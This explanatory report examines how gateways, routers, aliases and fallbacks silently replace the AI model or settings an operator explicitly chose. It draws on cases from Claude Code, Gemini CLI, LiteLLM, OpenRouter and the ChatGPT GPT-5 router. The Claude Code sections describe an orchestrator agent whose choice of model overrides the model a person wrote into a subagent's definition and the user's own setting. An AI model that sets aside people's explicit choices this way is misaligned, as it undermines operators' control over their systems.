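# When automated optimizers override an operator's explicit choice in AI systems

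## What counts as overriding an explicit choice?

Most organisations that use a large language model rent it from a company that runs it on its own machines, and they reach it through an application programming interface (API). Each request includes the name of the chosen model and can include other settings, such as the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers) and the context length (how much text it can take in at once). The request passes through several layers of software, together called the deployment stack, and some of them can replace the chosen values with others. This may be done to save money, shorten a wait, get a better answer or keep a risky request away from a particular model.

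Many such replacements are harmless, and operators (the people or organisations that configure and run these systems) set up many of them on purpose. The difficult cases are those where someone made an explicit choice, software replaced it, and that person still believed it was in effect.

### One request through the stack

Suppose a law firm has a contract-review application. The firm's developer tested it on a model with the invented name Heron Large and wrote that name into the code. A lawyer now uploads a lease.

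The application itself may hold several competing values for a setting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a model picked during a session outranks one named at launch, which outranks one stored in an environment variable (a value that the operating system passes to programs), which outranks one in a settings file, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. This ranking, called a precedence order, can differ between settings in the same product. In Claude Code, the launch option outranks the environment variable for the model, but the reverse is true for effort. Applications also translate names. The alias "opus" means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry platform, so the model it selects depends on where the request is sent.

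The model may also be chosen by an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents. When several sources name a model for a subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code, the orchestrator's choice when it starts the subagent takes precedence over all others, including the model a person wrote into the subagent's definition. Salesforce's *Configure Models in Agent Script* describes a ranking among written settings only, in which the most specific one wins. If the agent specifies Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of its subagents specifies Gemini 3.1 Pro, that subagent runs on Gemini.

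The law firm's request then reaches a gateway, a program that many organisations place between their applications and outside suppliers to manage keys, budgets and logs. A gateway can hold a list of fallbacks, which are models to use when the first one fails or declines a request. *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, from the documentation of the widely used gateway LiteLLM, describes lists that the software tries in order, including a separate kind for requests that a provider rejects under its content policy. A fallback may also have a smaller context window than the original model. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it skips any such fallback because part of the conversation would be lost.

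After the gateway, a request may pass through a router, which decides which model or supplier handles it. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many suppliers, normally keeps the model the customer named and chooses a supplier to run it based on price, speed and reliability. This choice can affect the output even though the model's name stays the same. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that one supplier may host the same model at several endpoints with different numerical precision, the number of bits used for each of the model's internal numbers. Lower precision is cheaper to run and slightly alters the output. By default, OpenRouter can also send a request to a supplier that doesn't support all of its parameters, and the supplier ignores the unsupported ones.

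The provider comes last. It loads and runs the model, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list what a provider could run in place of the advertised model: a smaller model of the same family, a lower-precision copy, a variant with extra training, or a model from another family. A provider might do this to increase its profit margin, or only because the machines that run the requested model are busy.

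### Four conditions

A silent override, as the term is used here, has taken place when all four of these conditions hold:

1. A party with the authority to choose made an explicit selection, naming a model or setting instead of accepting a default.
2. An automated component replaced that selection in the service of an objective such as cost, speed, quality or risk.
3. The value that took effect differed from the value selected.
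4. The party that made the selection received no notice, either beforehand or when the replacement happened.

Authority depends on what the other layers have left open. An employee who asks for a model that the employer has blocked has only expressed a wish, so software that refuses the request hasn't overridden anyone. Notice has to reach the person who made the choice. Claude Code, for example, lets an administrator cap reasoning effort. If a user asks for more, Claude Code applies the cap and, in an interactive session, writes the warning to a debug log. The user has no reason to open that log, so it makes more sense to count the warning as no notice.

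Whether a substitution overrides an explicit choice can depend on whose choice is considered, as LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* shows. An administrator can give a key (the credential that an application uses) a spending limit for each model and a chain of substitutes. In one of LiteLLM's examples, requests stay on the first model until they have cost $5 in a day, move to a second until it has cost $2, and then move to a third. LiteLLM describes the switch as happening "silently". The administrator who wrote the chain knows about it, but the gateway replaces the selection of the developer whose code names the first model, and that developer may not know.

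The developer's lack of authority to spend past the limit is a fair reason to say that the first condition fails for the money. It is a weaker reason to say that it fails for the choice of model, because LiteLLM's default behaviour enforces the same limit by blocking the request and returning a budget error, which lets the developer know. The fallback keeps the service running, but without the developer knowing which model is in use.

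### What the definition leaves out

Choosing "auto" does not meet the first condition. Microsoft's *model-router* is a trained model that picks another model for each prompt. The operator deploys it deliberately, sets it to favour quality, cost or a balance of the two, and can restrict it to a subset of models. Any model it picks from that subset is what the operator asked for. A pick from outside the subset would go against an explicit choice, because the operator selected the subset.

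An announced override meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. For example, when a safety filter moves a flagged request to a different model, Claude Code shows a notice in the main conversation's transcript, so the user can see the change and switch back.

A refusal does not meet the third condition, because no other value takes effect. For example, OpenRouter's customers can turn fallbacks off, and a request then fails if the chosen suppliers cannot serve it. The failure can be expensive for a business that needed an answer, but the customer's choice remains unchanged.

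Redirecting requests for retired models is closer to borderline. When xAI withdrew several versions of its Grok model in May 2026, it kept the old names working and sent requests for most of them to Grok 4.3, at low reasoning effort or none, and at Grok 4.3's price. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* disclosed this, so the fourth condition fails. The second arguably fails too, since the old model was no longer available to be weighed against anything. But an operator who missed the notice would get no error message, because the redirect is meant to prevent one, and might first learn of the change from the bill. Even the bill would not always reveal a change. Databricks, which resells access to other companies' models, announced that from November 19, 2026 it would redirect calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same price.

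A software bug fails the second condition because nobody set a component to produce the result, though the bug may cause the wrong model to answer or the right model to run with the wrong settings. In one case reported by InfoQ (2025), Anthropic traced complaints about its Claude models to three infrastructure faults, including a routing error, and denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

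Fraud by a reseller is the hardest of the six to exclude. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models in places where the makers do not offer it. They tested 24 endpoints from three such services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with the typical answers of known models. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed check does not establish what the seller intended. A seller who simply puts one model's name on another has misdescribed the product, but no component has weighed anything, so the second condition fails. *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect a different practice, in which a provider automatically sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bills for the advertised one. From the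 buyer's side, this meets all four conditions and is a silent override, and the false bill also makes it fraud.

### Why a bug and a policy look alike

These distinctions depend partly on facts that an outsider cannot observe. Cai and colleagues frame the auditor's problem as a statistical test. P_spec(y | x) is the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) is the probability that the service gives that answer. The null hypothesis, that the provider is honest, is that the two are equal for every prompt the auditor might send. A difference on any prompt counts as substitution. However well such a test works, it addresses only the third condition. An auditor cannot learn from it whether a cost rule, a fault or fraud caused the difference, or whether anyone sent a notice.

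Even the third condition is not always clear. Honest providers adjust how words are sampled from a model, usually without documenting it, and these adjustments change the answers too. According to *API-TAIL*, the developer of one of the models it audited applies a repetition penalty at its own endpoint, so a naive comparison could wrongly conclude that the developer isn't serving its own model.

A policy change and a bug can also occur together. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Later that month it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and in April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the combined effect as looking like "broad, inconsistent degradation". None of the three was a silent override under the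 four conditions. The lower default replaced nobody's explicit selection, and Anthropic had explained it in a dialog inside the product. But users could not have worked this out from the answers alone, and even with full access to its own systems, Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug.

Whether a behavior counts as an override sometimes depends on what the company meant its product to do. In *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user had specified a model in a subagent's definition, but the orchestrator named a different model whenever it started that subagent. Cursor's staff called this a known bug and later changed the behavior. In Claude Code, the orchestrator's choice also takes priority over the definition, but this is the documented behavior.

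### Four names for one model

At the law firm, the gateway's daily budget for Heron Large has run out by the time the lease arrives. The gateway sends the request to a cheaper model, Heron Small, and labels the answer with the name the application asked for, which leaves four records of "the model".

| Record | In this example | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | Heron Large | The developer, who tested the application on it |
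| Displayed model | Heron Large | The lawyer, and anyone who later audits the review |
| Served model | Heron Small | The client whose lease it reviewed |
| Billed model | Heron Small | The firm's finance department |

The label is realistic. LiteLLM's *Response Headers* notes that the gateway often rewrites the model name in the response body to match what the client asked for, while separate header fields identify the deployment that answered. The lawyer, looking at a screen, almost certainly cannot tell which deployment answered, though a developer who knows to read the headers can.

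The difference between the model requested and the model served matters most to the developer and the client, because the tests that justified using the application were run on another model. The difference between the model displayed and the model served harms the lawyer, who might have read a small model's work with more suspicion, and it leaves a false entry in the file for any later audit. Finance has no complaint, because the firm is paying for the model it received. Its ledger is the only accurate record that anyone in the firm routinely looks at, but the people who keep it have no reason to care which model read the lease. If the bill had listed Heron Large, finance would have been harmed too, and the case would have started to resemble the reseller's.

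Suppose that Heron Small overlooked a break clause. Somebody has to answer for the mistake, and the candidates include the developer who chose a different model, the administrator who wrote the budget rule and the lawyer who signed the review. The firm also needs a way to correct the system. The developer can enter Heron Large again, but the gateway will keep replacing it while the budget rule stays in force. Somebody must therefore decide which layer's setting prevails when the developer's model and the administrator's budget cannot both be honoured.

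## How does a stack come to replace the model that was chosen?

The law firm's gateway had a crude rule that sent every request to Heron Small once the day's budget for Heron Large ran out. Routers usually decide request by request, estimating the quality and cost of each available model's answer and picking the model with the best balance of the two. The operator's chosen model can lose that comparison. The stack can also replace it without a comparison because a server is busy, the model's name now refers to a different model, or another setting overrides the operator's choice.

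### The routing objective

A typical router picks the model m with the highest value of

q(m) − λ · c(m)

Here q(m) is the estimated quality of the model's answer, usually between 0 and 1, c(m) is the cost of getting it, and λ (lambda) converts that cost into units of quality. At λ = 0.2 per dollar, saving a dollar makes up for losing 0.2 of quality.

*LLMRank* (2025) applies this rule with λ set to zero, 1,000 and 100,000. The nonzero values are large because one query costs a tiny fraction of a dollar. If a query costs a hundredth of a cent, λ = 1,000 takes 0.1 off the model's score. At λ = 100,000 the deduction is 10, which is larger than any possible difference in quality, so the choice depends on price alone.

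Other routers use similar rules. The standard one in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) scores each model by a weighted average of its predicted chance of being right and its cheapness. In *IPR* (2025), the user states how much quality they would give up compared with the best model, and the router picks the cheapest model within that limit. *R2-Router* (2026) predicts the quality each model would reach at several levels of spending, then picks a model and a spending level together, so a router of this kind could replace an operator's choice of both.

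The person who picks a model does not always control the weight on cost. *R2-Router* lets the user set it. In its cost experiments, *SeLMRoute* (2026) tuned this weight, λ, on validation data and then fixed it. Commercial tools may not expose such a setting. In *More configurable numeric routing* (2026), a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers, asked to set the scores at which requests would go to each of four models. At the time, the tool routed requests only between Google's fast Flash model and its stronger Pro model.

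### Estimating quality in advance

Cost is fairly easy to predict from a price list, but quality is harder because most routers have to estimate it before any model has answered.

FrugalGPT, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, avoided part of the problem with a cascade. It sent a request to a cheap model first, a trained scorer rated the answer, and if the score was low, the request went to a stronger model. If a cheap answer costs $0.05 and an expensive one $0.50, the cascade costs less than using the expensive model alone when the scorer accepts more than 10% of the cheap answers, ignoring the scorer's own cost. However, someone who chose the expensive model gets the cheap model's answer whenever the scorer accepts it.

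RouteLLM, from 2024, chooses a model before any model answers. Its developers trained it on preference data, records of people comparing two answers and voting for the better one. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a preference-trained router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would win and uses the strong model if that probability exceeds a threshold α. This threshold serves the same purpose as λ. Raising α sends less traffic to the strong model, so an administrator could set it to meet a spending target.

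Such a router can keep working after somebody swaps in a pair of models it wasn't trained on. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, this should work as long as the requests that gained most from the old strong model also gain most from the new one, and performance falls as that relationship weakens. The router may therefore override an operator's choice based on an estimate about models that were not in its training data.

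The training labels can also favour cheap models. The same paper works through a case in which a small model succeeds on 60% of requests and a mid-sized one on 90%. If a developer tries each model once per request and labels the request with the cheapest model that succeeded, 60% of requests get the small model's label and 36% get the mid-sized model's. Neither model succeeds on the remaining 4%. A router that learned to predict the most common label would then send every request to the small model, and 40% of the answers would be wrong.

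More recent research routers use other signals. *IPR* trains its estimator on scores from a reward model, a model that rates answers the way people would. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) tests, in simulation, a router that keeps learning from the quality and cost of each answer. Such a router could start sending a given kind of request to a different model without anyone changing a setting.

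Some working products use simpler routers that don't need an explicit λ. The developer sidwan02 (2026), in *[Gemma x Gemini CLI] Add an Experimental Gemma Router*, contributed a router for Gemini CLI that runs a small Gemma model on the user's own computer. Gemma labels each request simple or complex according to a written rubric, and the tool then sends it to Flash or Pro. Google's *gemini gemma* describes the purpose as saving the cost of a classifier in the cloud. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a similar component. According to Strands Agents' *strands.models.routing.classifier_strategy*, it asks a classifier model one closed question, and the model picks from candidates with neutral labels such as c0 and c1. In both designs, the wording of the rubric or policy determines how much quality to trade for money, which makes the trade-off harder to find and measure.

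### How much the choice counts

None of the formulas above contains a term for the chosen model, so the choice has no effect unless the designer builds it in. The designer can add a hard constraint, which makes the router consider only the chosen model, or a bonus, which adds points to that model's score but still compares it with the others.

Suppose the law firm's router estimates that, for a lease, Heron Large (A) has a quality of 0.92 and costs $0.50, while Heron Small (B) has a quality of 0.88 and costs $0.05. The router gives A a bonus of 0.10 because the firm chose it.

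At λ = 0.2 per dollar, A wins:

- A: 0.92 − (0.2 × 0.50) + 0.10 = 0.92
- B: 0.88 − (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.87

At λ = 0.4 per dollar, B wins:

- A: 0.92 − (0.4 × 0.50) + 0.10 = 0.82
- B: 0.88 − (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.86

| How the choice enters | Winner at λ = 0.2 | Winner at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | A | A |
| Bonus of 0.10 | A | B |
| Not at all | B | B |

The firm's selection, the models, the prices and the lease all stayed the same. The stack overrode the firm's choice because somebody raised λ, which the firm cannot see, past about 0.31, where the two scores are equal.

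A's advantage in quality and its bonus add up to 0.14. This justifies paying up to $0.70 more for A than for B at λ = 0.2, but only $0.35 more at λ = 0.4. A actually costs $0.45 more, so the same bonus is large enough at λ = 0.2 and too small at λ = 0.4.

λ need not change for this to happen. At λ = 0.2, A would also lose if its price rose above $0.75, or if the router raised its estimate of B's quality to 0.94. Even the removal of an unrelated model could do it. Many routers rescale costs to run from 0 to 1, and *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* does so with the highest cost in its dataset. Suppose that the firm's router simply divides every cost by the highest in its pool, which is a third model at $1.00. A and B then keep the costs 0.50 and 0.05. If the provider retires the third model and the router recalculates the scale, A's cost becomes 1.0 and B's 0.1. At an unchanged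 λ of 0.2, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.86, exactly as if λ had doubled.

A bonus suits someone who mildly prefers a model, but it is a poor fit for the law firm, which has no evidence about how Heron Small performs on leases. A hard constraint fits that case better, although the lawyer gets an error if Heron Large is down.

Some choices are never considered. The gateway described in Google Cloud's *Overview of model routing* compares the model name in a request with rules the operator has configured, and uses a default model if none matches. A developer who asks for a new model that has no rule yet would get the default instead of an error. Users of a May 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool could not select a subagent's model. A reply to one user's complaint in *Cursor CLI*, a thread on the company's forum, explained that the setting offered only one model.

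### When the chosen model is busy

A stack can replace the chosen model because of overload or an outage, without scoring quality. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can list up to three fallback models, which the tool tries in order when the main model is overloaded or unavailable. It shows a notice when it switches, and it tries the original model first on the next message. Rate limits and billing errors don't trigger a switch. Neither the startup screen nor the status command displays the fallback list, so a person who inherits a colleague's settings file might first learn about it from a switch notice in the middle of a task.

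According to Google's *Model routing*, either an exhausted quota or a server error can make Gemini CLI fall back to another model, but by default the user must approve the switch. The replacement can last for one turn or for the rest of the session. Certain internal calls, such as those that complete a user's prompt, start on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fall back silently to Flash and then to Pro, so the replacement can be more expensive as well as cheaper.

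The order in which software runs its checks can determine whether it honors a user's explicit choice. *feat(routing): Initialize model routing architecture* (abhipatel12, 2025) describes a first design for Gemini CLI in which the router checked for a capacity problem before it checked whether the user had set a model. If the tool was already in fallback mode, the router changed a request for a Pro model to Flash and never ran the check that protected the user's choice. It left a request for a Lite model unchanged, because the user had presumably wanted to save money.

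A router can also depart from the order in which an operator listed the models. By default, a router built with Strands Agents tries models in the declared order, but Strands Agents' *strands.models.routing.fallback_strategy* gives priority to whichever has failed least. Suppose an operator lists three models. The first fails, the second answers instead, and later the second fails too. The router then tries the third model before the first, because the third has no failures on record. This suits an operator who only wanted an answer, but not one who ranked the third model last because its answers were poor.

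### Names that change their meaning

An alias lets a provider change the model while the customer's settings stay the same. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Code's alias "opus" has pointed in turn to Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's published version history. A team that wrote "opus" in a settings file when it pointed to Opus 4.8 has since been switched to a new model twice without editing the file.

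Choosing an alias arguably means agreeing to let the model behind it change, but that argument doesn't cover people who chose a fixed version and then had it turned into an alias. When users who connected directly to Anthropic's API had saved Claude Fable 5 as their model, a later release of Claude Code changed the saved value to the alias "fable", which now leads to Fable 5.1. The startup screen showed "(auto-updated)" once. The release did not change project settings or settings managed by an employer. Anthropic also moved saved choices of Fable 5.1 to the alias, immediately for individual Pro and Max subscribers and, on team and enterprise plans, after the organisation allowed it. Users can switch back by giving the full version name. The startup message makes the first of these changes an announced override, but a user who missed it would still have "fable" in the settings file and might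 assume they had written it.

Within Claude Code, one alias can mean different versions in the same week. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that if the main conversation runs on Opus 4.7, a subagent whose definition says "opus" also runs on Opus 4.7, whatever the alias means elsewhere. The orchestrator cannot name an exact version when it starts a subagent, because the parameter for choosing the model accepts only aliases. If a person has written an exact version into the definition and the orchestrator passes "opus", the alias replaces that version, and the subagent may run on a different one.

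### Settings that have no effect

A stack can run the chosen model without the chosen settings. OpenRouter's suppliers may ignore parameters they do not support, and a similar loss can happen inside an application. Some Claude models, but not Opus 5.5, let users turn off extended thinking, the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Claude Code keeps a saved "off" setting, but Anthropic notes that it has no effect on Opus 5.5. If a user had chosen the alias "opus" and turned thinking off, both choices would have worked while the alias pointed to Opus 5. When the alias moved to Opus 5.5, thinking came back on, and users pay for the tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) it uses.

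Pinning an exact version can disable a setting. Claude Code determines which features a model supports by matching its identifier against known patterns. Companies that reach Claude through a cloud platform often use their own identifiers or deployment names, which may not match. If the name doesn't match, Claude Code leaves features such as effort levels switched off, even if the model supports them. An operator who knows about the problem can fix it by listing the model's capabilities.

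Effort settings do not always reach subagents either. A subagent follows the level a user picks for the session only if it runs on the same model and its own definition doesn't set another level. If someone misspells the name of a field in a subagent's definition, Claude Code ignores that line without an error message. If that field is the model field, the subagent runs on whatever model comes next in the precedence order.

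### Which setting wins

The table shows the documented precedence orders, as of late 2026, for Gemini CLI's main conversation and for a Claude Code subagent. Each tool uses the first entry in its column that supplies a model.

| Step | Gemini CLI, main conversation | Claude Code, subagent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command-line flag at launch | Model that the orchestrator names when it starts the subagent |
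| 2 | GEMINI_MODEL environment variable | Model in the subagent's definition |
| 3 | Model in the settings file | CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL environment variable |
| 4 | Local Gemma router, if the user has enabled it | Model of the conversation or subagent that started it |
| 5 | Default, which is "auto" | |

In Gemini CLI, a user's choice of model takes priority, and the tool chooses automatically when the user hasn't named one. Google promises that a model named at launch "will always be used", but the tool can still propose a fallback if that model fails. Google's *Gemini CLI model selection (/model command)* also warned that neither the launch flag nor the command for switching models changes which models subagents use. A user who had picked one model could therefore find others in the usage report. These rules now affect fewer people because Gemini CLI stopped serving individual consumer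 accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Business subscribers on the Standard and Enterprise plans kept their access.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator, an AI agent, can override the user's choice of model for subagents. Suppose a user's main conversation runs on Opus, and to save money the user sets the environment variable for subagents to Haiku, a smaller model. A colleague has written a code-review subagent whose definition specifies Sonnet, a mid-sized model. The review runs on Opus if the orchestrator asks for Opus, and on Sonnet if it names no model. The user's variable takes effect only if the orchestrator names no model and the definition has no model field. Even the value "inherit" in that field overrides the variable, and would run the review on the main conversation's model, Opus. An installed add-on can override all of these by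 setting a model as the subagent starts.

If the user also sets CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE to 1, Claude Code ignores the model in subagents' definitions and stops the orchestrator from naming one. The review then runs on Haiku. Two kinds of subagent still use the parent conversation's model: forks, which are copies of the conversation so far, and skills (reusable sets of instructions) that run in a subagent and specify "inherit". The user can therefore override the orchestrator, but only if they know that the obvious variable just sets a default and that a second one is needed to enforce it.

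The built-in Explore subagent, which searches a codebase, normally uses the parent conversation's model. If that model is Fable, Anthropic's most capable tier, Explore runs on Opus instead for people who connect through a Claude subscription, an Anthropic Console account or an ordinary gateway. It stays on Fable on Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and some other platforms. Anthropic gives no reason for this cap in its description of the agent, though cost is a plausible one. The user chose Fable for the conversation but did not choose a model for Explore, so the cap is closer to a default than to an override. Setting CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL to Fable does not lift the cap. To do that, the user has to add the second variable or define a custom subagent named Explore with its own model.

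An employer's list of permitted models overrides all of these settings. If the list blocks a subagent's model, Claude Code may substitute the newest permitted version of the same family. Otherwise it tries the environment variable and then the parent's model. It warns the user when this happens to a subagent that the main conversation started in an interactive session. Before June 2026, according to the Claude Code Daily Briefing (2026), the list did not cover models set for subagents, so a subagent could run on a model that the employer had ruled out.

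A user's settings can also conflict with files the user never wrote. In *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a user of OpenAI's coding tool reported that the tool's model catalogue could switch on a new subagent system even though the local settings had turned it off. The user regained the old subagent controls by editing a private copy of the catalogue.

Published orders of precedence go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the Claude Code Digest (2026) reported that a model picked during a session would now persist after a restart, even if the project's settings named another. Anthropic's current documentation describes the opposite behavior, in which the project's model applies again at every launch and the user's saved choice stays on file without taking effect. The startup screen names the settings file responsible, so an attentive user can find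 out why the model has changed, but nobody is watching that screen when a script starts Claude Code overnight.

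## Which choices have been overridden to save money, time or capacity?

The evidence for overrides varies in strength. In the strongest cases, the company that runs the software has confirmed what happened. In others, a log shows which model the software called. In the weakest, users noticed that answers had become faster, shorter or stranger and guessed why. Some of the best-known complaints are about a changed default, not an overridden choice, and in some cases the software moved people to more expensive models.

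### Asking the model what it is

People who suspect they have been switched to a different model often ask the chatbot for its name. The answer is weak evidence, because a language model cannot inspect how a request was routed or check which company's machines it is running on. It generates a likely answer, which depends on how the developer trained it to introduce itself, any instructions the application adds to the request, and which chatbot names were common in the training text.

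Suppose the law firm's application opens every request with the words "You are Heron Large, a legal assistant." When the gateway switches to Heron Small, it passes on the same words, and Heron Small will almost certainly identify itself as Heron Large. Even when the provider hasn't switched models, a new model may give the name of an older model or a competitor's, because its training text contains far more about them. A user could then accuse an honest provider of fraud.

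How much an answer is worth depends on this ratio:

P(answer | chosen model) / P(answer | substitute)

With the firm's instruction in place, both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is about 1 and the lawyer learns almost nothing. Suppose that without the instruction, Heron Large gives its own name 90% of the time and Heron Small answers "Heron Large" 30% of the time. The ratio is then 3, so a lawyer who had thought the two models equally likely should now be 75% confident that Heron Large is answering.

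Models can also be wrong about why a switch happened. In *Switching models against my wishes*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's support forum, one user's work kept moving from the model Grok to Opus. When the user asked Grok why, Grok's reply attributed the switching to corrupted preferences and suggested editing an internal database. Cursor's staff warned against this because the same file holds the user's chat history. They said the more likely cause was the button that starts building from a plan, which has its own model setting. The user had been changing only the setting in the chat window.

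A request ID is better evidence than a model's answer about its own name, because the provider can use the ID to look up what its systems did. Cursor's staff ask for one in most of these disputes. Outsiders without these records can compare many answers statistically, but they can learn very little from a single answer.

### The GPT-5 router

Until August 2025, people chose a ChatGPT model from a menu, and many never switched from the default, GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess", as Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, partly to make the menu unnecessary. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models behind a router, which read each message and sent it either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower reasoning model that can work on a hard question for minutes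 before answering.

On the same day, OpenAI began removing eight older models from ChatGPT. According to the release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), saved chats with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5, those with the reasoning model o3 in GPT-5 Thinking, and those with o3-pro in GPT-5 Pro. ChatGPT users had no transition period with both old and new models available. Developers who used the old models through the API kept access to them.

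Many users objected. Some had come to depend on GPT-4o for creative writing, roleplay or emotional support and found GPT-5 worse for these uses. Others disliked not knowing which model would answer. Altman promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, ChatGPT's standard paid plan. By August 12 it was in the menu for all paying users, who could also turn on a setting to get o3 and GPT-4.1 back. GPT-4.5 returned only for subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan because, Altman said, "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the processors that run the models).

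OpenAI also said that it had fixed buggy routing, which confirms part of the complaint about the router. Other parts are guesses. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested to Goldman, but could not confirm, that the router might be sending parts of one question to different models and joining the results, which would explain some contradictory answers. Users who suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them were also guessing.

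GPT-5's router greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman reported that it had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These company figures measure use, not whether the answers improved. The Plus figure probably includes some people who selected GPT-5 Thinking by hand, as paying users could. OpenAI spent more on every question that the router moved up to a reasoning model, which counts against the assumption that a provider's router exists to save the provider money.

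On December 11, 2025, OpenAI turned off automatic switching to reasoning models for most of its users, namely those on the free plan and on Go, a $5-a-month plan available in some countries. Their messages then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching.

Explanations for the rollback differ. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes release notes in which OpenAI presented the change as a way "to maximize choice". OpenAI also told *Wired* that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. The Decoder cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because they did not want to wait minutes for an answer. Gizmodo and The Decoder both add that reasoning models are expensive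 to run.

These explanations could all be true. A user who gives up during a three-minute wait has shown a preference for quick answers, and OpenAI has still paid for the computing. Keeping the router for Plus and Pro is consistent with either explanation, since those subscribers help pay for the computing and may be more willing to wait. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, but the episode shows that a routing formula has to account for waiting time as well as money. OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button that stops the model's reasoning and requests an immediate reply, so users could choose not to wait for a slow answer, one message at a time.

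Only some of these changes replaced an explicit choice:

| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Did it replace an explicit choice? |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | The router picks a model for each message sent to GPT-5 | No, because the user has named no particular model |
| August 7, 2025 | Saved chats on removed models open in a GPT-5 model | Yes if the user had picked the old model, no if it was only the default |
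| August 12, 2025 | GPT-4o is back in the menu for paying users | No, it restored a choice |
| December 11, 2025 | Free and Go users get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they select Thinking | No, it changed a default |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o and several other models leave the menu again | Yes for those who had picked them, with notice |

The saved chats are the most debatable entry. When xAI redirected requests for its retired Grok models, one could argue that it had overridden nothing because the old models were gone. That argument is harder to make for GPT-4o, which OpenAI was still serving to developers on the day of the launch and restored to ChatGPT within a week. OpenAI had decided that people should use something else. However, the release notes disclosed the switch, so this was an announced override, although the announcement came too late for anyone to prepare.

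The December change was milder because users who selected Thinking still got it. But the change took away a service that some free users had come to rely on, which had also automatically sent messages to a reasoning model when they showed signs of distress. Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI was counting on people not to look for the option. Few probably would, since under 1% of free users had used reasoning models before the router started choosing for them.

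In August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o for the second time on February 13, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so users had at most about six weeks' notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice before removing the original GPT-5 models from the menu on the same date.

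### Gemini CLI moves from Pro to Flash

Google's Gemini CLI was short of capacity soon after its release in 2025. In *So, how exactly does Gemini CLI decide between Pro and Flash?*, on the project's discussion page, team member ryanjsalva explained that people who signed in with a Google account got a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the faster Flash. After two or more slow responses from Pro, the tool switched to Flash for the rest of the session. Demand in the first week had made slow responses more common than the team wanted.

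A brief shortage could therefore have a long effect. Suppose a developer starts work at 9:00 and Pro responds slowly twice in the first ten minutes. Pro recovers by 9:15, but the session stays on Flash until the developer restarts the tool, which may not be until the next morning. Claude Code's fallback avoids this by trying the original model again on the next message.

Google admitted the practice, but it did not override a choice for most of these users, because the free tier did not let them choose a model. ryanjsalva wrote that there were no plans to add that option. Developers who wanted a specific model could use an API key. The stated aim was that users would eventually not have to think about which model was running.

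That aim is harder to defend when users have chosen a model themselves, and the first design of the tool's router could switch their requests from Pro to Flash during a capacity problem. Google later made the fallback require the user's approval by default. This lets the user decide, but only if someone is at the keyboard to answer the prompt.

### DeepSeek announces a switch and withdraws it

In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned a much broader replacement that would have sent every API request for its V4 Pro model to the new, smaller V4.1 Flash. It announced the plan on September 9 and the next day postponed the start to noon Beijing time on September 14. In the launch notice for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) promised to bill the redirected requests at Flash's lower rates and to keep redirecting them until V4.1 Pro was ready, but gave no date for V4.1 Pro.

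The switch never took place. On September 11 DeepSeek decided to keep V4 Pro available after the 14th with no change in billing. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) attributes the decision to "user demand". The launch notice still describes the original plan, so anyone who finds only that page will be misled.

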